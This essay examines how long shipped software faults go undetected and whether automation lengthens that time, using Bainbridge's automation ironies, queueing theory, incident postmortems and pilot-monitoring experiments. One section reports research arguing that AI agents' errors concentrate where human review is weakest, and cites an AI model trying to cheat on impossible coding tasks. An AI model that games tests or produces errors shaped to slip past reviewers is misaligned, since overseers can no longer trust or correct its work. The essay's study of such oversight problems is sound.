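# How long escaped failures go undetected, and whether automation slows their detection

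## Escaped failures, error rates and detection time

Before software teams ship a change, meaning release it to users, programmers review each other's code and run automated tests on it. An escaped failure is a fault that was present when the work shipped but that no earlier check had caught. Its detection latency is the time from shipping until a person or a tool recognises it.

The time it takes to detect failures can change while the share of faulty work stays the same. A team might let through as many faults per hundred changes as it did last year but take twice as long to find each one. It is an open question whether automation slows detection in this way as software agents write more of the code that people used to write. In a 1983 paper on automation, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave a reason to suspect that it does.

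The term "escaped failure" covers a fault from the day it ships, even if nothing has yet gone wrong. Engineers who study dependability use "failure" more narrowly. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) treats faults, errors and failures as separate threats. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) follows Laprie's terminology, in which a fault is a latent imperfection in code or design, and a failure is the incorrect behaviour people can observe once something activates the fault.

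### The dates in the life of one fault

On May 29, 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks that each request to Google Cloud is authorized and within quota. The new code did not properly handle blank fields in a policy. Google released it region by region, which normally exposes a problem before it reaches everyone, but the faulty code ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and no such change was made during the rollout. On June 12, a policy change with blank fields entered the system. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing in every region. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, a company that depends on Google Cloud, includes Google's full incident report, which gives most of the fault's dates.

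| Event | Date or time (Pacific) | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and review | before May 29, 2025 | – |
| Shipping | from May 29 | 0 |
| First harm | June 12, about 10:45 a.m. | 14 days after shipping |
| Detection | by about 10:47 | 2 minutes after first harm |
| Diagnosis | by about 10:55 | 10 minutes after first harm |
| Repair (faulty path switched off) | by about 11:25 | 40 minutes after first harm |
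| First public report | about 11:45 | 1 hour after first harm |

The detection latency of this fault was fourteen days. Time to repair, which is measured from detection, was under forty minutes for most regions, though the largest took up to two hours and forty minutes to recover. Public disclosure came about an hour after the first crash. A team that measured from the first crash would record a detection time of two minutes, which fairly reflects how fast Google's alarms and engineers responded but leaves out the two weeks in which a single policy edit could have brought the service down.

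Harm can also begin almost at once and still go unrecognised for days. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change to the company's coding tool that shipped on March 26, 2026. The change should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The bug had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed it on April 10, 15 days after the change shipped, and Anthropic published its account on April 23, 28 days after shipping.

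Anthropic does not say when anyone first recognised this bug, so its detection latency is between zero and fifteen days. Using the repair date as the detection date would overstate the latency, and using the publication date would overstate it more. Recovering the missing date from commit logs and user reports would require separate work.

### Terms for failures that nobody has found yet

If a company ships 1,000 changes in one week and 20 contain an escaped failure, its escape rate for that week is 2 percent. The escape rate includes failures nobody has found, so a list of bug reports does not show it directly.

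Four weeks later, people have found 12 of the 20. The other 8 are live failures, meaning they have shipped and remain undetected. The survival function S(t) is the probability that a failure is still undetected at time t after shipping, so for this group S(4 weeks) is 8/20, or 0.4. The detection hazard is the chance that a failure still live at the start of a short interval is detected during that interval. In the fifth week people find 2 of the remaining 8, so the hazard is about 25 percent a week.

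In the notation of *A Bayesian Survival Analysis on Long COVID and Non-Long COVID Patients*, a medical paper that sets out the standard formulas, T is the time until the event and f(t) its probability density. Then S(t) = P(T > t), and the hazard is

h(t) = lim P(t < T ≤ t + Δt | T > t) / Δt = f(t) / S(t), as Δt goes to zero.

Dividing by S(t) matters because the number of failures a team finds doesn't show how well it is detecting them. A team that finds two failures in a week is detecting well if eight are live, but badly if eighty are.

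Now suppose the company closes its records ten weeks after shipping, and one of the 20 failures later turns out to have been live that whole time. In those records the failure is right-censored at ten weeks, meaning its latency is known only to be at least ten weeks. Excluding it would bias the average downwards, because slow cases are the most likely to be undetected when the records close. Standard methods keep it and assume that censored cases have the same prospects as those still being followed. *Survival Analysis Part I* states this assumption for patients. A company that stopped logging bugs for a product because its users had left would violate the assumption.

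The hazard depends on circumstances as well as on the fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that began on August 5, 2025, when the company's servers started misrouting about 0.8 percent of requests to one of its models. Users complained in early August, but their complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary feedback, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change caused far more requests to be misrouted, up to 16 percent in the worst hour on August 31. The bug had not changed, but many more people now encountered it. Anthropic concedes that its engineers still did not immediately connect the jump in complaints with the load-balancing change.

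### Three meanings of a constant error rate

A claim that automation left the error rate unchanged can refer to at least three quantities. Suppose the company with 1,000 changes a week and a 2 percent escape rate uses software agents to double its output to 2,000 changes.

If the number of faults per change is constant, the escape rate is still 2 percent and 40 failures escape each week, up from 20. If the number of faults per week is constant at 20, the escape rate has halved to 1 percent and the average change is safer than before.

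Most teams have a count of the faults they find each week, but that count can hold steady at 20 whether 20 or 40 failures escape each week. At 20 escapes a week, detection keeps pace, but at 40, the number of undetected failures grows by 20 every week.

The hypothesis about automation concerns faults per change. It is about what happens to failures after they escape, so it could hold even if the escape rate stayed the same.

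### Why delay matters when the rate is fixed

A result from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, connects the delay with the number of live failures. In a queue with average arrival rate λ and average wait W, the average number of items present is L = λW. John Little published a proof in 1961. Live failures form such a queue, with shipping as the arrival and detection as the exit:

live failures = escapes per week × mean detection latency in weeks.

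With 1,000 changes a week and a 2 percent escape rate, 20 failures escape each week. If the mean latency is 4 weeks, the product contains 80 live failures on average. If the latency rises to 8 weeks, it contains 160. In both cases the escape rate is 2 percent, and the company finds 20 failures a week once the number of live failures has stabilized.

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof that the average number of items in a system equals the arrival rate times the average wait. Suppose N items pass through a system over a time T, the system is empty at the start and end, and the items spend a total time A inside. The average number present is then A/T, which equals the arrival rate, N/T, times the average wait, A/N. Little explains that the same total can be used for both averages because an item in the queue is also waiting. The proof doesn't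 require items to leave in a particular order or arrive at a steady rate. He also points out that if the arrival rate is given in advance, only a shorter average wait can reduce the average number in the system.

The step from 80 to 160 needs a steady state. Escapes must arrive at a stable average rate, mean latency must be stable and finite, and enough time must have passed since either changed. The simplest case is a constant detection hazard h, where S(t) = e^(−ht) and the mean latency is 1/h. A mean of 4 weeks then corresponds to a hazard of 0.25 a week and a mean of 8 weeks to 0.125, so the hazard ratio (the hazard in one group divided by the hazard in the other) is 0.5. If the hazard suddenly drops from 0.25 to 0.125 for every live failure, old and new, the number of live failures t weeks later is 160 − 80e^(−t/8). That is about 131 after eight weeks and 156 after twenty-four, so a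 company that checked one month after the change would see much less than the full effect.

If some failures never leave the product, the number of live failures does not reach a steady state. If one in twenty escaped failures stayed, the company in the example would add 52 permanent live failures a year.

Short observation windows cause a different problem by making the average latency look too short. Little extends the proof to a system that already holds items when observation starts and still holds some when it ends, using a wine cellar as his example. The formula stays exact, but W now means the average time that bottles spend in the cellar during the window, excluding any ageing before or after it. Over a 13-week quarter, the company with 80 live failures and a true mean latency of 4 weeks has 80 failures at the start and 260 new ones. These 340 failures spend a total of 1,040 failure-weeks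 live during that time, an average of 3.1 weeks each, which is almost 25% below the true latency.

The number of live failures measures exposure to damage, not the damage itself. The Google fault had no effect for fourteen days and then took down services worldwide, while many other live failures will never cause any harm. For a given mix of faults, though, twice as many live failures means twice as many chances for an input to trigger one.

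### Which bugs escape

Escaped bugs are an unrepresentative sample of all bugs. Cotroneo and colleagues collected fixed bugs from open-source C/C++ and Java projects on GitHub and compared 7,128 that had escaped testing with 7,128 from the same projects that developers had caught before release. They sorted the bugs automatically by issue labels and the wording of the report, and used who had filed it when those were unclear. A report with "steps to reproduce" pointed to an escaped bug, and one that mentioned a failed test pointed to a bug caught earlier. They checked 400 cases by hand and found 12 misclassified.

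Of all the traits measured, the age of the function containing the bug best separated escaped bugs from bugs caught earlier. Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when neither group tends to have higher values, was 0.63 in C/C++ and 0.39 in Java. Ignoring ties, this means that a randomly chosen escaped bug is in an older function than a randomly chosen earlier-caught bug about 81 percent of the time in C/C++ and 69 percent in Java. In C/C++, escaped bugs also tended to be in code with more past changes and more past bugs. Code size and complexity made little difference in either language.

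Cotroneo and colleagues suggest that old code depends on unwritten assumptions about state and ordering, which tests of the current version do not recreate. That is plausible, but some of the gap may come from how age is measured. If age is counted up to the fix, a fault that goes unnoticed for a year adds a year to its function's age, so slow detection alone would make the function look older. The figure is also the age of the function, and the fault may have been introduced much later.

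The study also measured how long issues took to close. The median was 25 days for escaped bugs in C/C++ and 28 in Java, compared with 14 days in both languages for bugs caught earlier. These times cover only diagnosis and repair, because they are counted from when somebody opens the issue, after the bug has been detected. The data also can't show an escape rate, since they include only bugs that people found and fixed, and don't count all the changes that shipped.

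The comparison does show that where a change is made is strongly related to whether its faults escape, and it may well affect how long they stay hidden. If people give AI agents the new, self-contained modules and keep the old core for themselves, or the other way round, a raw difference in detection latency could be due entirely to differences in the code. Cotroneo and colleagues conjecture that AI-assisted development will make old, complicated components more prone to escapes. A fair test has to compare changes to similar code, with similar use and a similar mix of faults. The hypothesis is that, among such changes and at the same escape rate, escaped failures have a lower detection hazard in automated work than in human work (a hazard ratio below 1).

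## What Bainbridge argued about monitoring automatic systems

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described what happens to the people who run industrial processes once machines take over the controls, taking some of her examples from aircraft cockpits. She wrote that designers often see the human operator as unreliable, yet leave the operator every task they can't work out how to automate. They also expect the operator to watch the automatic system and notice when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that people cannot do this well, however motivated they are.

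Bainbridge gave reasons why someone who monitors an automatic system is less likely to notice a failure promptly. She did not measure how long failures go unnoticed, or compare automated and manual work with the same share of faults. The prediction that escaped failures go unnoticed longer in automated work, even at the same escape rate, is an inference from her reasons.

### How the latency prediction follows

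A simple model makes the inference explicit. Suppose a live failure produces a visible sign e times a week on average, at random times, and whoever sees a sign recognises it as a failure with probability p. The detection hazard is then

h = e × p,

and the mean latency is 1/(ep). If a failure shows two signs a week and people recognise one sign in eight, the hazard is 0.25 a week and the mean latency is 4 weeks. If people recognise only one sign in sixteen, the mean latency is 8 weeks, with no change in the number of failures.

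Some failures show no signs for the first d weeks. Their mean latency is d + 1/(ep), so four weeks without signs also raise the mean from 4 weeks to 8. More attentive people would not shorten those four weeks, because there is nothing for them to see.

Poor monitoring should also weaken the checks before shipping, which would raise the escape rate. But the rate can stay constant despite worse monitoring if the automated system introduces fewer faults. Suppose people introduce 100 faults in 1,000 changes and reviewers catch 80, while agents introduce 40 faults in 1,000 changes and reviewers catch 20. In both cases 20 failures escape, and the escape rate is 2 percent. Latency may well rise with the agents, though, if the reviewers who missed half of the agents' faults before release are also the people who would have to notice them afterwards.

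### Why a monitor notices less

Bainbridge's best-known reason, which cites Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, is that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. If so, an operator would be more likely to detect the same failure in the first ten minutes of a watch than in the third hour. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

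Bainbridge also argued that a long record of acceptable operation weakens monitoring. This would affect an operator who had just come on shift as well as a tired one. As a result, each failure may last longer as failures become rarer.

Both of these reasons lower p. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects, so that no trend is visible until the failure is beyond control. For example, suppose a tank is leaking and an automatic valve keeps its level constant. As the leak grows, the valve opens wider and the level gauge stays on target. The reading starts to fall only when the valve is fully open, and by then the leak is large.

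*Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 review by Strauch that reuses Bainbridge's title, describes an aircraft accident that followed this pattern. A Boeing 747-SP lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet, about 300 miles from San Francisco. The uneven thrust pushed the nose to one side, and the autopilot held the course with steadily larger corrections. When the autopilot reached its limit, it sounded an alert and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a steep spiralling dive. The pilots recovered and landed. The investigators faulted the captain for failing to monitor his instruments properly.

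Bainbridge also thought that monitors lack the knowledge of a process's current state that people build up while controlling it. Operators of manual plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. She wrote that operators carry in their heads the results of their own predictions and decisions about the process. An operator who has just closed a valve and expects the temperature to fall will notice if it doesn't, while a monitor who hasn't made that prediction may think the same reading is normal.

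Bainbridge used this point mainly to explain why people take over badly in an emergency, so applying it to detection extends her argument. She did remark that manual operators notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they look at as part of their control task, but added that they may be as poor as people monitoring an automatic system at noticing changes in other variables. The advantage of manual control would then be limited to the variables the operator is using.

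Longer-term knowledge also fades, because people develop it and keep it accessible only by using it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. If that is right, a study done in the first years of automation could miss a change in the time taken to detect failures that appears only with the next generation of staff.

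Bainbridge's last reason is that people cannot follow fast decisions. When designers can fully specify a decision, a computer makes it faster than a person can, weighs more dimensions and applies more exact criteria. The operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. A wrong decision that seems acceptable therefore stays in place until its consequences show. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the monitor has no better standard to apply, and Bainbridge called the task impossible.

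### Her remedies and their limits

Since people cannot watch for rare events, Bainbridge wanted automatic alarms with sound signals to do it, and "if necessary even alarms on alarms". But too many flashing lights confuse the operator, and somebody still has to notice when the alarm system itself is not working.

Operators also have to interpret an alarm correctly. Strauch recounts the rupture of an oil pipeline near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. Alarms went off in the control room almost immediately, but for more than 17 hours the operators took them for signs of a column separation, a break in the flow inside the pipe. They twice ran the pumps to raise the pressure, which pushed more oil out. Supervisors agreed with the wrong diagnosis, and the operators learned of the rupture only when a company employee contacted them from the site. If the first alarm counted as detection, the recorded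 latency would be close to zero, even though nobody recognised the failure until the next day.

To catch failures that automatic corrections camouflage, Bainbridge proposed that automatic systems should also monitor variables for unusual movements. In the tank example, an alarm on the valve position would reveal the leak long before the level fell. She rejected graceful degradation, a gradual loss of performance, as an aim for computers because a slow decline is hard to notice, and wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". The drawback can be serious, since a system that stops at every irregularity also stops providing the service that its corrections would have preserved.

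Bainbridge argued that if people must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and a pace they can follow, even when this is not the most technically efficient way. A company that automates for speed has an obvious reason not to slow the computer down for this.

Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator if that is impossible. Simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. Operators who deal with alarms all day get practice from their ordinary work, but those running the most successful automated systems rarely need to intervene and so may need the most training.

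Bainbridge warned against the popular idea of keeping operators alert by artificially increasing the number of events they have to notice. If designers did this by making the computer fail more often, operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study by Ephrath (1980) in which a system performed worse with computer aid, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. Her warning is about failures used to hold people's attention, but failures planted for measurement could also damage trust if operators encountered them often.

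### From the control room to shipped work

Nobody watches released software the way an operator watches a panel, so the half-hour limit on attention has little bearing on the weeks after release. The limit may matter when a programmer reviews a long queue of changes before release. A lapse there lets more faults escape, but it affects how long failures go undetected only if the faults it lets through are harder to notice later.

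The speed of each decision also matters less in shipped work than in a control room, because an agent may write a change in two minutes but anyone can inspect it for months afterwards. Bainbridge concluded that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, which is a reason to expect better detection in shipped work. Higher volume can bring the time pressure back, since a company that doubles its output from 1,000 to 2,000 changes a week with the same staff gives each change half the attention. Her point about standards applies at any pace, because a reviewer who could not have done the work may still be able to say only that it looks acceptable.

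A long acceptable record probably has a similar effect on teams that check an agent's changes, though more slowly. A team that has found nothing wrong with the last 500 changes has less reason to audit the next one, or to suspect it when something odd happens.

Software that compensates for its own problems can camouflage failures in the same way. A program that retries failed requests or substitutes a default for a missing value can keep producing plausible results while the fault remains. People write such code too, so it delays detection more in automated work only if agents write more of it than people do, or more often patch symptoms without finding the cause.

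Programmers have a different form of the running knowledge that operators have about the current state of a plant. They know what a piece of code is for and why it looks the way it does. This knowledge can last for months and helps them connect a strange complaint with a recent change. Someone who only approved an agent's change may never have had it. A company also loses this knowledge about human-written code when its author leaves.

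The largest difference is how long a fault can wait before something triggers it. Google's Service Control fault went undetected for fourteen days, and all but about two minutes of that time passed before the first crash. If engineers had taken four minutes to notice the crashes instead of two, the latency would have grown by about 0.01%. Only examining the code or testing it with blank fields could have revealed the fault much sooner. For failures like this one, the quality of monitoring hardly affects latency, and automation would lengthen it only if people were less likely to re-examine automated code or test it with unusual inputs.

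### Errors that look right to a reviewer

Bainbridge attributed missed failures to the position of the person monitoring. Failures may also be harder to see when a machine has done the work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue this in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) about AI agents that do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended.

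Their main reason is optimisation pressure. Developers train agents on human approval, which tends to remove the errors that human judges notice and leave the ones they don't, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, which reviewers do not think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents also produce more work than people can review carefully, and some of it may rest on arguments that people cannot follow. Because agents share weights and training data, their errors are likely to be correlated.

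In the model above, most of this lowers p even for a fully alert reviewer. None of it depends on watching in real time, so it applies to shipped work more easily than the half-hour limit does.

Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument and do not measure detection times. They also do not hold the escape rate fixed, because they think AI-generated research could contain more errors after review than comparable human research. Their argument is strongest for tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They consider writing code for an experiment a task with clear criteria. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026, tried to cheat 45 percent of the time on impossible coding tasks, but acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

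A fault that looks right to a reviewer can still cause a crash the first time a customer uses the software, so faults that are hard to catch in review don't always go undetected for long. Correlation between errors might even help detection, because once someone has found one instance of a mistake that many agents make, they can search for the same pattern everywhere.

### Later cases and criticism

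Strauch, who investigated accidents for the US National Transportation Safety Board, considers the problems Bainbridge described still unresolved. He counted about 1,800 scholarly works citing her paper by November 2016. Besides the 747 and the pipeline, he describes three airliner accidents, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, in which pilots relied on the automatic throttle to control airspeed and failed to notice that the speed was wrong. The throttle malfunctioned in the first two accidents, while in the third it had stopped controlling the speed, and the only indication was a small change on a display.

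The best reply is that accident investigators mostly see cases where monitoring failed, because flights on which the crew noticed a problem promptly rarely lead to an accident report. A collection of accidents therefore cannot show how often monitors succeed or whether manual crews would have done better. Strauch also reports that accidents have become rarer. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States, whereas the two most recent fatal commercial accidents when he wrote were in 2009 and 2013. He credits better hardware, software, procedures, oversight and training. Automatic records can also help people detect trouble, as when airlines analyse flight-recorder data to find problems such as excessive descent rates into particular airports.

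The fall in accidents does not show whether automation slows detection. Fewer failures, or better recovery from them, would reduce accidents even if people took longer to notice each failure.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, apply Bainbridge's method to her own field. They argue that human-factors engineers use training, procedures, design and automation to suppress variability in how people work. But systems function because people vary what they do to fill the gaps between the work designers imagined and the actual work. In one of their examples, a study of operating rooms, staff had to reconfigure a new monitoring display before every procedure to make it usable, and they came to call the result the "normal" screen.

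If Hollnagel and Dekker are right that some detection depends on people departing from the prescribed task, a stricter checklist for reviewing agents' work could reduce detection. They also criticise the substitution principle, the assumption that a new tool can take over a job without changing anything else, and say Bainbridge did not explicitly address it. This matters for the latency prediction because a company that brings in agents may also change what it builds, how often it ships and who reads the code. A difference in latency therefore need not come from weaker monitoring.

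Strauch's accident record is the best reply to Hollnagel and Dekker's criticism of the remedies, since he attributes part of the improvement to procedures and training. One of their own cases also supports training, because they fault the idea that pilots moving to the Boeing 737 MAX needed no extra training when the aircraft contained software the pilots did not know about. Their paper is also conceptual and does not compare detection under strict and loose procedures. Their objection to the substitution principle is harder to answer, so a study of latency would have to record what else changed when the agents were introduced.

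### When the inference should fail

If most escaped failures crash or give plainly wrong results the first time they run, people will recognise them whoever wrote the code. Latency then depends on how soon the faulty code runs, and the hazard ratio should be close to 1. The ratio should also be close to 1 if customers find most of the failures, because a customer with a wrong invoice usually doesn't know whether a person or an agent wrote the billing program.

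Automation could shorten the time failures go undetected if companies also use it to look for them. Bainbridge thought automatic alarms had to do the monitoring. These alarms help most when they can detect failures that the system they monitor cannot.

Automation may also free people to look for problems. Bainbridge cited experiments by Ephrath and Young (1981) in which manual control worked better for a single control loop, but an autopilot gave better overall control in a complex cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse (1981) found that pilots using an autopilot reported less planning in abnormal environmental conditions but more during aircraft emergencies, perhaps because they no longer had to fly by hand. These studies concerned control and planning, so they are only indirect evidence that automation helps people look for problems.

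The inference also holds only if the people who might notice failures rarely see them. If output doubles and the escape rate stays the same, the same staff may encounter twice as many failures. If they have time to investigate, that gives them more practice and less reason to trust the system. Automation should slow detection most when agents have good reputations and their failures are few and hard to notice.

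Finally, later work may expose the failures. Bowkis and colleagues accept that in most fields later research or real-world behaviour often reveals errors that reviewers missed, but they treat alignment as an exception because a mistake there could cause a catastrophe before anyone corrected it. Code that people run and rework every week gets this kind of correction whoever wrote it, while code that seldom runs and nobody has reason to reopen gets very little.

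## How quickly people notice failures in systems they monitor

Since the 1960s, researchers have used simulators to time how long people take to notice that a system has failed. In the experiments closest to Bainbridge's argument, a person either steers by hand or watches an autopilot steer. The experimenter changes how the system behaves without telling the person, then measures how long they take to report that something is wrong.

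Such an experiment tests the latency prediction directly only if failures are equally common in both conditions. If the automated runs contain fewer failures, people may notice them more slowly just because they are rare.

Average detection times also depend on how researchers treat failures that nobody reports. Experimenters usually count a failure as missed if the person has not reported it by the end of the run, so its detection time is right-censored at that point. If researchers average only the reported failures, people who notice the easy ones quickly and miss the rest will look faster than people who notice nearly everything.

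### Steering compared with watching

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection*, had five student pilots detect control failures in two conditions. In one, the student used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target. In the other, the student watched an autopilot do this about as accurately as the student had. At random intervals, the computer caused a failure by changing the controls so that the stick, which had mostly set the cursor's speed, now mostly set its acceleration. Students pulled a trigger when they noticed the change. If they had not done so within six seconds, the controls returned to normal. Each student encountered 30 failures in each condition.

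All five students noticed failures faster when they were steering. The average latencies appear only in graphs whose scale runs from about two to four seconds, so the difference is at most about two seconds.

But the students also missed more failures when they were steering. With no other task, they caught an average of 48 percent while steering and 69 percent while watching, and every student caught more while watching. False alarms were about equally common, at 12 and 14 percent of the six-second intervals without a failure. The abstract calls detection while steering "only slightly less accurate", as does the abstract of Wickens and Kessel's (1979) journal article of the same title. That description is based on a score that combines hits with false alarms, and it makes the difference sound smaller than the raw counts do.

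Students who were steering could be both faster to detect a failure and more likely to miss it, because their rate of detection fell within the six seconds. Their detections accumulated quickly for a little over a second and slowly after that. Detections by students who were watching accumulated at a steadier pace, which was faster than the later pace of those steering. Wickens and Kessel attribute the early advantage to the feel of the stick. A student who adjusts to the changed controls moves the hand differently and can feel the difference. The adjustment also reduces the error on the screen, so a student who misses the early cue has less error to notice afterwards. The autopilot did not adjust, so its errors stayed visible.

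The hazard ratio for watching compared with steering was therefore below 1 at first and above 1 later. After six seconds, 52 percent of the failures were still undetected when students steered and 31 percent when they watched. If the detected failures took an average of 2.5 seconds to notice when students steered and 3.5 seconds when they watched, the average failure would have stayed undetected for about 4.3 of the six seconds in both conditions. The experiment is good evidence that people notice some failures sooner when they steer, but weak evidence that failures go undetected longer overall when people only watch.

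Five students is also a very small sample. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Wickens and Kessel (1977) tested three subjects and concluded that the advantage of manual control grew when people had a second task. That interaction disappeared in the study with five subjects.

*The Internal Model* reports early results from an experiment that Kessel and Wickens published in a journal in 1982. The abstract lists 16 subjects, but the method section lists 18, which fits the statistical tests. One group steered for three days and then watched for three, a second group did the reverse, and a third watched on all six days. Every group had about five failures in each 150-second run.

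This time people who steered were both faster and more accurate. Their advantage on a combined score for speed and accuracy was about five times as large as in the earlier experiment. The people watching did about as well as before, while the people steering had improved. Kessel and Wickens suggest that students who alternated between the two tasks had learned to rely on the screen and neglected the feel of the stick. The accuracy result explains why some reviews credit manual control with better accuracy even though the 1979 abstract does not. Even so, the plotted latencies all fell between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds.

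People who had steered first were better at monitoring than people who were new to the experiment. Three days of monitoring practice brought no such gain. People who had monitored first had a small advantage on their first day of steering, but it was gone by the second. These comparisons involve only six people on each side and a few days of practice at one task, but they support Bainbridge's concern about staff who have never done the work themselves. A company that wants someone to monitor agents' code might do better with a former programmer than with someone who has only approved agents' changes.

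*Is Something Wrong?*, a review of failure-detection research (Gawron, 2019), describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) in which 30 maritime students had to diagnose faults in ship systems. Some used a tool that required them to enter values from the affected subsystems, and others used one that made the whole diagnosis automatically. Both tools gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic tool took more incorrect actions. After the experimenters removed the tools, the students who had entered values themselves solved problems in a more structured way. These results concern diagnosis and skill, and do not show how soon anyone noticed a fault.

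The advantage of steering may not extend far outside the laboratory, depending on its source. Programmers have no joystick, so the advantage would not carry over to software if it comes from what the hand feels, but it might if it comes from knowing what one has just told the system to do. Gawron reports that Kessel and Wickens tested the first explanation in 1978 by comparing a joystick that resisted movement with one that did not. They expected detection to be worse without the resistance, but it was not. This result weakens the first explanation, although people can still feel their hands move without resistance from the stick.

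### Pilots who noticed more while watching

Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, found the opposite with professional pilots. Fifteen of them landed a simulated aircraft without being able to see the runway. In each run, they controlled both axes, one axis, or neither by hand. A failure pushed the aircraft off its path sideways or vertically. Pilots detected it significantly faster when the autopilot was controlling the axis that failed. According to Gawron, they missed failures only on axes they were controlling by hand.

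Ephrath and Curry varied the control mode separately from the kind of failure, so the failure rate appears to have been the same in both modes. People detected failures faster and missed fewer of them when they were watching, whereas the results of Wickens and Kessel's first experiment involved a trade-off between speed and misses.

Ephrath and Curry also measured workload. According to their abstract, it was lowest when the autopilot flew the whole approach and highest when the pilot was in control. Gawron reports the opposite in a review, that workload rose with the amount of automation. The abstract is more likely to be right, and it fits the usual explanation of why the pilots flying by hand did worse.

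Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues (1968), in *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information*, also concluded that pilots were worse at noticing faults when they flew one axis by hand than when they monitored a full autopilot. Eighteen airline pilots each flew 39 approaches in a Boeing 707 simulator, and the experimenters made instruments fail equally often in each control mode. But pilots took over an axis only after the autopilot had failed on it, so every instrument failure during manual control was the second fault of that approach. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of manual control from the effect of having just dealt with another fault.

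In 1981, William Rouse proposed a way to reconcile the conflicting results, in a passage that Gawron quotes. He suggested that controlling a system helps people detect failures if the control task gives them useful cues and leaves them enough capacity to use them. Otherwise, the task only adds work and distracts them from looking for failures.

This fits the two kinds of experiment fairly well. In Wickens and Kessel's task, the failure changed how the cursor responded to the stick, so people who were steering had a cue that people who were watching lacked. In the landing simulator, the failure gradually displaced the aircraft without changing how it handled. Pilots flying by hand got little extra information about it and had a demanding job to do at the same time.

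Rouse's condition about capacity should account for the kind of work as well as the amount. Gawron describes a 1980 experiment in which Wickens and Kessel gave people a second task. When people were only watching the system, mental arithmetic made them worse at noticing failures, but a steering task did not. People who were already steering did worse when the second task was also steering. For someone who reviews code, other reading and reasoning would probably be the most harmful distraction.

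### A recent test with airline pilots

The newest and most informative of these comparisons is *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 licensed pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-engine aircraft. In one scenario, the left engine gradually lost all power over 60 seconds. In the other, ice built up and slowly made the nose rise. Each pilot flew each scenario once by hand and once with the autopilot, so failures were equally frequent in both conditions. The researchers varied the order and added four other flights to make the test flights harder to recognise. They told the pilots that the flights were for evaluating the simulator's realism, but also asked them to call out anything unusual.

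Pilots took an average of 20.4 seconds to detect the engine failure with the autopilot and 20.75 seconds when flying by hand, which is practically no difference. They took 77.7 seconds to detect ice with the autopilot and 69.8 seconds by hand, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). The published standard deviations are about as large as the means, which is impossible given the ranges in the same table, so they cannot be used to judge how much the pilots varied.

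The average detection time for ice understates how much the autopilot affected how quickly pilots noticed the problem. The aircraft began to stall after about 90 seconds, which alerted anyone who had not yet noticed. Eight of the 20 pilots found out this way with the autopilot on, compared with two when they flew by hand. Without the stall, those eight would have taken longer to notice, and the difference between the averages would probably have been larger. Similarly, a bug that eventually crashes a program can go undetected only until the crash.

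The engine result illustrates Rouse's condition. When flying by hand, 13 pilots noticed the aircraft rolling and yawing before any other sign. With the autopilot on, the aircraft held its heading, and 13 pilots noticed a falling pressure reading on an engine gauge first. The autopilot hid one sign but gave pilots time to look at another. There was no gauge for ice. With the autopilot on, the main early sign of ice was the control column moving forward by itself, and pilots with their hands on the column noticed the ice an average of 23 seconds earlier than pilots without. The pilots had chosen where to keep their hands, so those who held the column may also have been more careful in other ways.

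Manual control did not always expose the problem. The two pilots who noticed the ice only at the stall had apparently been correcting for it without realising. Wickens and Kessel had mentioned similar observations from the 1960s, in which people adapted to a change in the controls so well that they never noticed it. People can hide a failure by compensating for it, as Bainbridge said automatic control does. A programmer does something similar by adding a workaround for an odd result without asking what caused it.

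Aviation authorities warn that when a small aircraft flies in icing conditions, the autopilot may hide changes that a pilot would feel through the controls. Their guidance, cited in *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (Van den Eijkel, 2023), the thesis behind the later paper, recommends that pilots consider flying by hand when they can see ice on the aircraft.

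The experiments that held the failure rate equal, or appear to have done so, give mixed results:

| Experiment | People | Failure | Speed of detection | Missed or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wickens and Kessel | 5 students | Sudden change in the controls | Faster when steering | More missed when steering (52% against 31%) |
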